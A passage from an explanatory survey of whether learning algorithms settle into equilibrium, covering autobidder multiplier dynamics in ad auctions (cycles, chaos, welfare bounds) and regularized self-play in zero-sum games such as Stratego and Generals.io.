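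This only partly explains why learning often settles. The shrinking is a pattern in numerical results, and the search took 11 minutes with 30 steps, so much finer grids were impractical. The guarantee covers the average play of agents that know their exact expected payoffs, whereas real bidders learn from the auctions they enter. The set also shrinks slowly when values are nearly certain or very heavily skewed towards the top.

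### When everyone knows the values

First-price auctions are harder to analyse when the bidders' values are fixed and known. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) studies *mean-based* rules, which seldom choose an action whose past average payoff is clearly worse than another's. What happens depends on how many bidders share the highest value:

| Bidders with the highest value | Do the strategies converge? | Do the bidders play an equilibrium in nearly every round? |
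|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Not always | Yes |
| One | Not always | Not always |

The last row describes the most common situation in practice, since two buyers seldom value an item identically. Ahunbay and Bichler's conditions guarantee convergence for gradient learners when at least three bidders share the highest value. With only two, convergence depends on the spacing of the permitted bids, and finer steps among the low bids guarantee it. An auctioneer could therefore make bidding more predictable by adjusting that spacing.

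Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, removed the restriction on ties by finding further kinds of regret that gradient learners avoid. Values and bids are whole numbers. If the two bidders with the highest values use gradient learning, and the others bid any way they like up to their own values, the seller's long-run average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus 2. The winner's average value for the item is at least the highest value minus 2. When the top two values are more than 2 apart, average revenue converges to the second-highest value and the winner's average value converges to the highest. With values of 100 and 60, for example, the bidder with 100 wins nearly every time and pays 60 on average, as in a second-price auction.

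This result predicts revenue and who wins, but it doesn't show that the strategies ever stop changing. A seller can use it to forecast revenue, but it isn't enough for an auditor who needs to know next week's bids.

### Mixed learning rules and large steps

All these auctions are simple. One item is for sale, the bidders care only about profit, and most of the results assume that the bidders are alike. Advertisers often have spending targets as well, which tie their bids in one auction to what happens in others.

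Bidders may also use different learning rules, a case that the single-item proofs for private values don't cover. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study an auction that divides a resource such as network bandwidth in proportion to the bids. They prove that, under certain conditions, bids converge to the unique Nash equilibrium if the bidders all use gradient learning, all use a follow-the-regularized-leader rule, or all give best responses. When they mixed two rules in simulations, the bids sometimes failed to reach equilibrium, but each bidder's average payoff stayed close to its equilibrium level.

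Even an exact potential game can become unstable if agents adjust too sharply. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) finds limit cycles and chaos in congestion games, which are potential games. Suppose two identical programs each choose between two roads, and each road's delay equals the number of cars on it. After every round, both programs multiply each road's probability by $e^{-\eta c}$, where $c$ is the road's expected delay and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If both start at the same probability near one half, they settle at one half when $\eta$ is below 4. When $\eta$ is above 4, both shift too much probability to the less crowded road, which makes it the more crowded one, and then they swing back. The potential function guarantees improvement only when one player moves at a time or the steps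 are small enough, so a developer who speeds up learning can destabilize a game whose payoffs haven't changed.

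## Automated bidding for advertisements: unpredictable paths, bounded losses

Bidders in ordinary auctions want profit, but many online advertisers give their bidding software a different goal, which changes whether the bids settle. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an advertiser who wants as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day and at most $2 per click on average. The advertiser gives these limits to an *autobidder*, a program that does all the bidding and is usually supplied by the advertising platform. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls this the prevalent way to manage a campaign, so most autobidders now compete against other autobidders.

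### One multiplier per advertiser

A limit such as $2 per click on average is a *return-on-spend target*. Under this target, a click is worth $2, so an ad slot with a 50% chance of a click is worth $1. The advertiser meets the target if the slots it wins are worth at least as much in total as it pays for them. Its *slack* is the total value of those slots minus the total it pays.

Autobidders commonly bid the same multiple of an ad's value in every auction. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows why that multiple is often above 1, even in second-price auctions, where a profit-seeker should bid the value. In the paper's example, an advertiser that bids its values wins two ads worth 8 in total and pays 7. This leaves a slack of 1, enough to cover the loss on a third ad that is worth 7 and costs 8. With a multiplier of 7/6, the advertiser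 wins all three ads, paying 15 for a total value of 15.

The right multiplier depends on everyone else's, so the software finds it by feedback, much as a thermostat does. It raises the multiplier when there is slack and lowers it when the advertiser is overpaying. In continuous time, the rule is

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = U_i(m_1,\dots,m_n),$$

where $m_i$ is advertiser $i$'s multiplier and $U_i$ is its slack at everyone's current multipliers.

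The multiplier is therefore a running total of past slack. Over any period, an advertiser's average slack equals the net change in its multiplier divided by the length of the period. If the multipliers stay within a fixed range, this average shrinks towards zero as the period lengthens, so every advertiser meets its target in the long run even if the bids never settle.

### Two bidders by hand

Suppose two advertisers repeatedly compete for two ads in second-price auctions. Ad A is worth 2 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2, and ad B is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 2 to bidder 2. As long as neither multiplier is more than double the other, each bidder wins the ad it values more and pays the other's bid, which equals the other's multiplier. Bidder 1's slack is then $2 - m_2$ and bidder 2's is $2 - m_1$. In the table, bidder 1 starts with a slightly higher multiplier, and each bidder adds half of its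 slack to its multiplier at every step.

| Step | Bidder 1's multiplier | Bidder 2's multiplier | Bidder 1's slack | Bidder 2's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.65 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.60 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.46 | 0.54 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 1.23 | −0.68 | 0 |

The gap between the multipliers grows by half at every step. By step 5, bidder 1 bids 2.74 for ad B against bidder 2's 2.45, and wins both ads. In the continuous version, the multipliers settle at 2 and 1. Bidder 1 wins both ads and pays exactly what they are worth to it, while bidder 2 gets nothing. If bidder 2 had started slightly ahead, the result would have been reversed. In another equilibrium, both multipliers are 2 and each bidder keeps its favourite ad, but play reaches it only if the bidders start exactly equal.

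Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded and the ads are numerous and small enough for slack to change smoothly. When a multiplier is above 1, raising it only adds ads that cost more than they are worth, which reduces the bidder's own slack. Any region of starting points therefore shrinks in area over time. The region inside a cycle would have to keep the same area, so no cycle can exist. With three bidders, volumes also shrink, but a cycle in three dimensions encloses no volume, so cycles become possible.

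### Rings of advertisers

Paes Leme and colleagues built such a cycle with three bidders in a ring. Each bidder usually wins one ad and sets the price of the next bidder's ad by coming second. When bidder 1's multiplier rises, bidder 2 pays more, loses slack and lowers its own multiplier. Bidder 3's ad then gets cheaper, so bidder 3's multiplier rises, which raises the price bidder 1 pays and pushes bidder 1's multiplier back down. In simulations, the multipliers oscillated in a stable limit cycle.

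In a ring of four, a rise in one bidder's multiplier travels around the ring and pushes that multiplier up further. The simulated ring therefore locked into one of two stable states, with high and low multipliers alternating around it. Rings with an even number of bidders locked, while those with an odd number cycled. Linking three rings of three bidders produced *quasiperiodic* motion, which combines two rhythms whose frequencies have an irrational ratio, so it never exactly repeats. Because this motion isn't chaotic, an observer can still forecast it far ahead.

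Autobidders can even form logic gates. Paes Leme and colleagues designed a NOR gate, whose output is high only if all its inputs are low. The output bidder always wins one ad, at a price that depends on the input bidders, and would have to overpay to win a second. If all the inputs are low, the first ad is cheap enough to offset the overpayment, and the output bidder's multiplier climbs to its high level. If any input is high, the first ad is too expensive for that, and the multiplier falls to its low level.

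Any logic circuit can be made from NOR gates. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that for any set of logical equations there is a market whose stable equilibria correspond exactly to the solutions. For example, the equations for three NOT gates in a ring have no solution, so the corresponding market never settles unless it starts exactly at an unstable equilibrium. Deciding whether such a set of equations has a solution is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe there is none. Even someone with a complete description of a market may therefore be unable to tell whether it has a stable equilibrium.

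Whether the multipliers settle can depend on the payment rule. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its multiplier times the ad's value, so its slack is $1 - m$ times the value it wins. Multipliers above 1 therefore fall and those below 1 rise, and Paes Leme and colleagues prove that they all converge to 1 in any market with many small ads. They also simulated auctions in which the winner pays a blend of its own bid and the second-highest bid. In one market of two linked rings, the oscillation stopped once the winner's own bid made up about 15% of the price. A platform could change its payment rule to prevent oscillation, but scaling every bid by one multiplier isn't necessarily the best strategy in a first-price auction, so some advertisers might switch to software that behaves differently.

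### A chaotic circuit made of advertisers

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same update rule that produces quasiperiodic motion can also produce chaos. The paper constructs a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit that engineers have studied since the 1980s because it is reliably chaotic. The circuit's state consists of two voltages and a current, each of which corresponds to one bidder's multiplier in the market.

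The main obstacle is that the two voltages push each other up, whereas a bidder who raises the price of a rival's ad pushes the rival's multiplier down. Anagnostides and colleagues solve this with a component they call *continuous negation*, a mirror bidder whose multiplier $\bar{m}$ stays close to $3 - m$, where $m$ is the original bidder's multiplier.

1. Both bid on an ad worth $k$ to the original bidder and $1.95k$ to the mirror bidder. All multipliers stay between 1.1 and 1.9, so the mirror bidder always wins, at a price of $km$. The original bidder wins and pays nothing, so its own multiplier is unaffected.
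2. The mirror bidder also buys from a supply of overpriced ads that nobody else wants. The ads have reserve prices, the minimum prices at which they sell, and these are spaced so that the mirror bidder loses $k(\bar{m} - 1.05)$ on them in total.
3. Adding up its slack gives

$$\frac{d\bar{m}}{dt} = 1.95k - km - k(\bar{m} - 1.05) = k(3 - m - \bar{m}).$$

The mirror bidder's multiplier, $\bar{m}$, falls when it is above $3 - m$ and rises when it is below, and a larger $k$ makes it track $3 - m$ more closely. The designer has the mirror bidder set the price of one of a third bidder's ads. When $m$ rises, $\bar{m}$ falls and that ad gets cheaper, which gives the third bidder slack and pushes its multiplier up. The circuit also contains a component with a bent response curve, which Anagnostides and colleagues reproduce with another set of ads at carefully chosen reserve prices.

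With $k = 100$, they estimated the market's largest Lyapunov exponent at about 0.142. They ran two copies of the market for 2,000 time units from starting points a hundred-millionth apart, measuring the gap every half unit and then resetting it to its original size. At that rate, errors grow tenfold about every 16 time units. By the formula for the forecast horizon, an observer who knows the multipliers to within 0.000001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1 can forecast about 81 time units ahead. The length of a time unit in hours depends on how quickly the software adjusts its bids.

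Average returns in the same market are easy to forecast. Since each multiplier moves within a range of 0.8, an advertiser's average slack over 1,000 time units can't differ from zero by more than 0.0008. An auditor who can't predict individual bids could still check that advertisers are getting the return they asked for.

Anagnostides and colleagues call this behaviour formally chaotic in their abstract, but their evidence of chaos in the continuous-time market is partly numerical. They prove that the market's equations can match the circuit's as closely as desired, but acknowledge that nearly identical equations can behave differently in the long run. In 1997 Galias proved that the original circuit is chaotic, using a computer to check a geometric condition with guaranteed error bounds. Anagnostides and colleagues found that the market appears to meet the same condition when $k$ is considerably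 larger than 100, but they didn't compute guaranteed bounds.

The market is also highly artificial. It needs a nearly continuous range of ads with specially chosen reserve prices, and in a version with finitely many ads, groups of identical bidders must start with equal multipliers. But Chua's circuit stays chaotic across a wide range of component values, so the market probably doesn't need to match the circuit exactly to be chaotic.

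### Chaos from large steps

Anagnostides and colleagues have a separate result for bidders who update in discrete steps, and here the market is very simple. It is the one from the worked example, with two bidders and two ads. If both bidders start with the same multiplier $m$, it changes at each step to

$$m\,e^{\eta(2-m)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When $\eta$ is below 1, multipliers that start near 2 settle there. At about 1.1, they can alternate between 1 and 3. From about 1.61 upwards, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that some starting points repeat every three steps. By a 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke, such a system also has cycles of every other length, as well as infinitely many starting points from which play never settles into a cycle.

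These steps are enormous. With $\eta = 1.61$, a multiplier of 0.62 jumps to 5.7 and then drops to 0.014, so an advertiser would bid almost six times what an ad is worth and then about 1% of it. The chaos also disappears if the software never bids below value, a natural precaution in a second-price auction. The multipliers then alternate between two levels. The proof also needs exactly equal starts, and a small difference can grow quickly, as the worked example shows. The theorem allows the non-settling starting points to be so rare that a random start would never hit one. Anagnostides and colleagues avoid the need for equal starts by using a single bidder facing reserve prices, whose multiplier follows the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, but this too requires large steps.

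As in the two-road congestion game, a developer can avoid this kind of instability by choosing smaller steps. That wouldn't help with the imitation of Chua's circuit, which is chaotic in continuous time.

### Cycles in live advertising markets

All these results show what can happen in markets that researchers built, but not how often live markets cycle or become chaotic. The best field evidence of cycling is more than twenty years old. For *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) obtained every bid on 1,000 leading search keywords from June 2002 to June 2003 in auctions run by Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003. Advertisers paid their own bid for each click, and higher bids got higher positions on the page.

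Edelman and Ostrovsky use an example of two advertisers, who value a click at $0.60 and $0.80, to illustrate what went wrong. When the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top position with $0.61. The first can't profitably beat that, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05 and keeps second place for much less money. The second then needs only $0.06 to stay on top. From there they outbid each other a cent at a time until they are back at $0.61.

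Some advertisers used software that did this for them, which made the cycles worse. On a chart, the bids form a sawtooth pattern that Edelman and Ostrovsky call "ubiquitous" in the data. It is a best-response cycle like the one in Shapley's game, and it is fairly easy to forecast because anyone who knows the two advertisers' limits can tell roughly where the bids will turn.

These were first-price auctions, the format in which the autobidders studied by Paes Leme and colleagues always settle. Overture's software was designed to get the best position at the lowest price, so it gained by cutting its bid as soon as a rival gave up. A return-on-spend autobidder, by contrast, compares total value with total payments and adjusts gradually. The auction format alone therefore doesn't determine whether bids will cycle.

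The cost of Overture's cycles is uncertain. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from an auction designed to make honest bidding optimal. For keywords with ten or more bidders on average, revenue would have been at least 7% higher. Across all keywords, the estimate was about a third lower than actual revenue. But all these estimates are too low, because they inferred the most each advertiser would pay from its highest bid of the week.

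By 2005, Google and Yahoo had both moved to rules closer to a second-price auction. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median stay at the top was 14 minutes on each site. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites swapped first place 14 times in under three hours, which looks like a bidding contest. But for "arthritis" on Google, one ad often stayed on top for hours with seven-minute interruptions by another. Those interruptions pull down the median, and they could have had causes other than rivals reacting to each other's bids.

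Recent public data are more limited. *Lightweight Auto-bidding based on Traffic Prediction in Live Advertising* (2025) tracks one campaign through a day on a live-advertising platform. It reports that the bidding parameters of a standard feedback controller "fluctuate violently", while a method that forecasts traffic keeps them steadier. The controller used only the most recent traffic, so ordinary changes during the day may explain the swings. Data from one campaign can't show whether rival autobidders were making one another's parameters fluctuate. Testing for that would require long, simultaneous records of competing advertisers' multipliers, which generally only the platforms have.

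### Why the losses stay bounded

Even if bids never settle, the ads may still go to advertisers who value them. Economists measure this with *liquid welfare*, the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for the ads they received. For one advertiser it is

$$W_i = \min\{B_i, V_i\},$$

where $B_i$ is the advertiser's budget and $V_i$ is the value of the ads it won, measured at its target price. The advertiser with a budget of $1,000 and a limit of $2 per click contributes $600 if it gets 300 clicks. If it gets 800 clicks it contributes $1,000, because it couldn't have paid more. The market's liquid welfare is the total over all advertisers.

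Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that a standard algorithm for advertisers with budgets achieves at least half of the highest possible expected liquid welfare, apart from an error that becomes negligible per auction in the long run. Lucier and colleagues designed an algorithm with the same guarantee for advertisers who have both budgets and return targets. Neither proof assumes that the bids converge.

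The reasoning is simplest for second-price auctions without reserve prices, when advertisers have only return targets and never bid below value. We can compare the outcome with the best possible allocation of the ads.

1. Take any ad. If the advertiser who should get it wins it, nothing is lost.
2. If somebody else wins it, the winner pays at least the bid of the advertiser who should have had it. That bid is at least the ad's value to that advertiser, so the price covers the lost value.
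3. Adding up all the ads, the best possible welfare is at most the actual welfare plus the platform's revenue.
4. Advertisers meet their return targets over time, so revenue can't exceed the actual welfare. The best possible welfare is therefore at most twice the actual welfare.

The first two steps apply to each auction separately, so they hold even if the bids change from one auction to the next. The last step needs only the long-run return, which the feedback rule guarantees because the multiplier keeps a running total of slack.

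Budgets complicate this because they can force an advertiser to bid below value. Lucier and colleagues use the same accounting argument for periods when this happens. If the multiplier starts and ends a period at about the same level, the advertiser must have spent its budget at about the planned rate, however erratic its bids were in between. It couldn't have contributed more than the amount it spent to the best possible liquid welfare, so little welfare is lost.

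Reaching an equilibrium wouldn't improve the guarantee. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) restates the known result that in second-price auctions, even the worst equilibrium gives at least half of the optimum. Suppose each bidder's favourite ad in the two-bidder market is worth $v$ to it instead of 2. The best total is then $2v$, but an equilibrium in which one bidder takes both ads gives $v + 1$. That is 75% of the optimum when $v$ is 2 and 50.5% when $v$ is 100.

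The guarantee requires all the advertisers to use the same algorithm with small steps, which is plausible when the platform supplies the software. It also requires the values of the ads to come from the same probability distribution in every round, whereas real traffic changes during the day. Low regret alone isn't enough. Gaitonde and colleagues show that advertisers with budgets can all have low regret while liquid welfare falls to an arbitrarily small share of the optimum. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover the market that imitates Chua's circuit, because an ad that fails to meet its reserve price brings in no revenue to offset the lost value.

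The guarantee also doesn't cover large steps, where the effect of chaos depends on the market. Anagnostides and colleagues found that in the two-bidder market with equal starts, chaotic bidding left average welfare and revenue at their equilibrium values. Each bidder keeps its favourite ad however much the shared multiplier swings. In the market with one bidder and reserve prices, both averages fell well below their equilibrium value of 2. At a step size of 3, the known long-run average of the logistic map implies that they fall to about 1.33.

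Simulations suggest that results under small steps are usually acceptable. Lucier and colleagues ran 16 bidders for 9,000 rounds in 12 simulated markets. The multipliers didn't always settle, but the advertisers stayed within their limits and their average regret kept falling. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, Gaitonde and colleagues found that Adam, an update rule popular for training neural networks, gave individual advertisers lower regret than the standard algorithm but reduced total liquid welfare. An advertiser choosing its software might therefore prefer a rule that makes the market less efficient.

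A guarantee about total welfare also doesn't determine who gets the ads. In the worked example, bidder 1 started with a multiplier only 0.2 higher than bidder 2's and ended up with both ads, although ad B was worth twice as much to bidder 2. The platform was guaranteed at least half the possible welfare, but an advertiser would have needed to know both starting multipliers to predict whether it would get two ads or none.

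## Self-play in two-player zero-sum games: convergence by regularization

Programs that play board games and poker, which are zero-sum, mostly learn by *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself. A single developer chooses the learning rule for both sides, so convergence should be easiest to engineer here.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the *value* of the game, whatever the opponent does. The average strategies of no-regret learners approach an equilibrium. But modern programs store their strategies in neural networks, and Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that neural networks are inherently hard to average over time. Researchers therefore want the strategies themselves to settle.

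### Circles in matching pennies

Suppose Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ be the probability that Row shows heads and $y$ the probability that Column does. Heads earns Row $2(2y-1)$ more than tails, and it earns Column $2(2x-1)$ less. Under replicator dynamics,

$$\dot{x} = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot{y} = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

These equations keep one quantity constant:

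$$C = x(1-x)\,y(1-y).$$

The product $C$ is constant because $x(1-x)$ changes at a proportional rate of $-2(2x-1)(2y-1)$, while $y(1-y)$ changes at the same rate with the opposite sign. At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, $C$ is 1/16, or 0.0625. If play starts with Row at 0.8 and Column at 0.5, $C$ stays at 0.04, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. Row's probability of heads swings between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Near the equilibrium, each cycle takes about 6.3 units of time.

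Perolat and colleagues prove that follow-the-regularized-leader play also keeps returning close to where it started in much larger two-player zero-sum games, with hidden information and several moves, provided the equilibrium gives every action some probability.

### From a circle to a spiral

A small reward for randomness breaks the loop. Choose a *reference strategy* for each player, such as showing heads half the time, and charge the player for straying from it. If an action has probability $p$ in the player's strategy and $q$ in the reference, the player pays $\eta \ln(p/q)$ for using it. This is a cost for actions the player uses more often than the reference does, and a bonus for neglected ones. The opponent receives whatever the player pays, which keeps the game zero-sum. With an even reference, Row's equation becomes

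$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\left[2(2y-1) - \eta \ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right],$$

and Column's changes in the same way. $C$ now rises whenever either player is away from one half, so play spirals inwards. Near the equilibrium, the distance shrinks like $e^{-\eta t}$. With $\eta = 0.2$, each lap leaves about 28% of the distance that remained before it.

Real programs update in steps, and steps push play outwards. A player who moves in a straight line along a circle's tangent ends up slightly outside the circle. If both players' steps have size $s$, each update multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by

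$$\sqrt{(1-s\eta)^2 + s^2}.$$

This is below 1 only if $s$ is less than $2\eta/(1+\eta^2)$. For $\eta = 0.2$ the limit is about 0.38, and for $\eta = 0.02$ it is about 0.04. A developer who weakens the penalty therefore has to shrink the steps too.

### The price of smoothing

In ordinary matching pennies the even reference happens to be the equilibrium, so the penalty does no harm. Usually it shifts the resting point to a *smoothed equilibrium*, in which inferior actions keep some probability, as they do for forgetful players in random games. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the shift with a version in which Row wins 10 instead of 1 when both players show tails. Solving for the resting points with an even reference gives:

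| Penalty $\eta$ | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Row's average payoff against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact equilibrium) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.63 | −0.14 |

The value of this game to Row is 0.69. Play settles fastest with the largest penalty, but an opponent who works out Row's strategy can then turn Row's advantage into a loss.

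A developer can't make the penalty tiny, because the learner may then not settle. In Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with 936 distinguishable situations, Perolat and colleagues started training with $\eta = 1$ and gradually lowered it. Training sometimes diverged at low values of $\eta$, and they got closest to equilibrium by stopping at 0.05. Two players switching to best responses could then have gained a total of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method that trains against an average of past strategies.

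### Moving the reference

*Regularized Nash dynamics* removes the bias without removing the penalty. It repeats three steps:

1. Penalize distance from the current reference strategies.
2. Let play settle in the penalized game.
3. Make the resting point the new reference, and start again.

If the reference is already an exact equilibrium, the third step changes nothing, because staying there incurs no penalty and no other strategy gives a higher payoff.

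In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) work through matching pennies with $\eta = 0.2$ and a deliberately bad first reference, in which both players nearly always show heads. The first resting point below is from their paper, and the others come from solving the same equations again.

| Round | Reference (Row, Column) | Resting point (Row, Column) |
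|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.90, 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Close to the equilibrium, each round cuts the remaining error to about a fifth. With $\eta = 1$, play would settle faster within each round, but each round would leave about 71% of the error, so the players would need more rounds.

The 2020 paper proves that the sequence of resting points converges to an exact equilibrium if every equilibrium of the game gives every action a positive probability. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that this condition is unnecessary. The proof also assumes that play settles completely in each round, which a neural network trained on sampled games only approximates.

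### DeepNash

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights, which makes bluffing important. Good play has to be random because a predictable player is easy to beat. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash applied regularized Nash dynamics to Stratego, using a neural network in place of the payoff table. DeepNash replaced its reference after a fixed number of training steps and phased in each new one gradually. Because the network gave every legal move some probability, the developers also had to filter out unlikely moves, many of which were blunders.

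DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, which placed it third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they couldn't measure how close it got because that would require finding the best response to it, which they call computationally intractable in Stratego. Their evidence for convergence is the theory for small games plus the match results.

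Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a stronger program, think the Gravon results overstated DeepNash's strength (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Most strong players had left the site by 2022. The opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked, so nobody could rerun the best-known demonstration of engineered convergence three years after its publication.

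### Stronger programs with simpler rules

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, and the match lasted three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses. The match was therefore a much better test of whether a strategy can be exploited than the Gravon games. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

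Ataraxos combines a penalty for predictable play with several limits on how far one update can change the strategy, and doesn't use a moving reference. The penalty and the learning rate both start high and fall during training, an approach that Sokota and colleagues call *dynamically damped* self-play. The step-size limit in matching pennies shows why the two should fall together. Lowering the penalty too cautiously left the program weak, while lowering it too fast brought quick early gains but then predictable play that was often easy to exploit.

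The same idea helps during a match. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays the game forward, and updates its strategy for that move once more, with a penalty for straying from the trained network. This search raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. When the developers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, well below the 2095 it had without search, because the search found moves that worked only against the quirks of its own network.

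These experiments measure playing strength, so they don't show directly that strategies stopped circling. A learner whose steps shrink will look nearly still by the end of training, whether or not it is near an equilibrium. Determined human opponents failed to find a reliable weakness in Ataraxos, which is stronger evidence that it ended up near one. However, a person can't search for weaknesses as thoroughly as a program trained to find them.

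In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, an online war game with hidden territory. They used a general-purpose *policy-gradient* method, which raises the probability of moves that led to wins. The program trained only against its current self, with a bonus for randomness and a cap on the size of each update. It topped the public rankings in all ten weeks that overlapped its two-month deployment, and beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports that researchers had long assumed methods built on game theory would clearly beat policy-gradient methods. The program's results are further evidence against that assumption.

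Straka and colleagues still benefited from averaging. They deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early stages, this averaged version beat the latest version at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, and it was still 32 points ahead late in training. If the strategy had stopped changing, the two versions should have played equally well. The gap may reflect leftover cycling or just noise in the updates, and the experiment can't distinguish them. Averaging parameters also isn't the same as averaging strategies, so the theorem about average play doesn't explain why averaging parameters helped.

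### Spinning tops

Perhaps these programs also succeed because the games people enjoy have fewer cycles among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in such games very weak strategies lose to nearly everything, very strong ones beat nearly everything, and many strategies of similar strength in between beat one another in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. Plotted with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game resembles a spinning top.

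They tested this on nine cases: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. For the board games, they built about 2,000 players from standard search programs. Some looked many moves ahead, some hardly looked ahead, and some tried to lose. After every pair had played twice, they removed duplicates, leaving about 1,000 players per game. For StarCraft II, they used the results of matches among 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

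To measure cycling, Czarnecki and colleagues treated each player as one action in a large game and computed the game's equilibrium. The players given positive probability in that equilibrium formed the top cluster. They removed that cluster, computed the equilibrium of the remaining players, and repeated this until no players were left. A player that beats all the others forms a cluster alone, while three players that beat one another in a circle form a cluster of three. In all nine cases, the largest clusters contained players of middling strength, and clusters were smaller towards the top and bottom.

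The sampling may have produced part of this shape. Large clusters are more likely at skill levels with more sampled players, and Czarnecki and colleagues get the same shape from randomly generated games in which most strategies have middling strength. They also warn that the StarCraft result may reflect how AlphaStar's agents were trained. A calculation for tic-tac-toe that doesn't use sampling gives a minimum length for the longest cycle among all strategies that search to a given depth. This minimum falls rapidly as the search gets deeper.

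Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, analysed more than 10,000 online human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found similar cycles, concentrated among players with middling ratings. They then trained one program against a population of earlier versions and another by ordinary self-play. Opponents trained specifically to beat each program won 8% of their games against the first and 26% against the second. Training only against the latest version can therefore leave weaknesses, even in a game with no hidden information.

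Czarnecki and colleagues found that population size mattered in their nine cases as well. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while nearly all populations above a critical size reached the strongest player.

Not every zero-sum game has this shape. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and in Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the clusters got larger towards the top. Strong play in these games requires mixing many strategies, each of which loses to some other. Skill alone doesn't remove these cycles, so convergence depends more on regularization in these games.

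The study also covers only symmetric two-player zero-sum games. These have a natural scale of strength because one player can gain only at the other's expense. Markets and negotiations have no such scale, since both sides can do well or badly together. Greater skill also need not end cycles in these settings. In Shapley's game, for example, every step of the cycle is already a best response.

### How much exploration many agents need

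Regularization can also make learning settle in games with more players, but it may have to be much stronger. *Q-learning* is a rule that pricing programs also use, and the version relevant here works like experience-weighted attraction. Its *exploration rate*, $T$, corresponds to $\alpha/\beta$, the ratio of memory loss to intensity of choice, so a lower $T$ brings the resting point closer to a Nash equilibrium.

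Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) report in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* that in 2023 they and Piliouras found a threshold exploration rate above which Q-learning converges to a unique equilibrium. This threshold rises with the number of agents, but in zero-sum games on networks any positive exploration rate is enough.

A simple example shows why a guarantee for all games has to rise. Each agent chooses heads or tails and earns 1 for every neighbour who makes the same choice. Mixing evenly is always a resting point. Suppose everyone's probability of heads rises slightly, by $a$. An agent with $k$ neighbours now earns $2ka$ more from heads than from tails, which pushes the probability up further, while exploration pulls it back with strength $4Ta$. Play returns to even mixing only if

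$$T > \frac{k}{2}.$$

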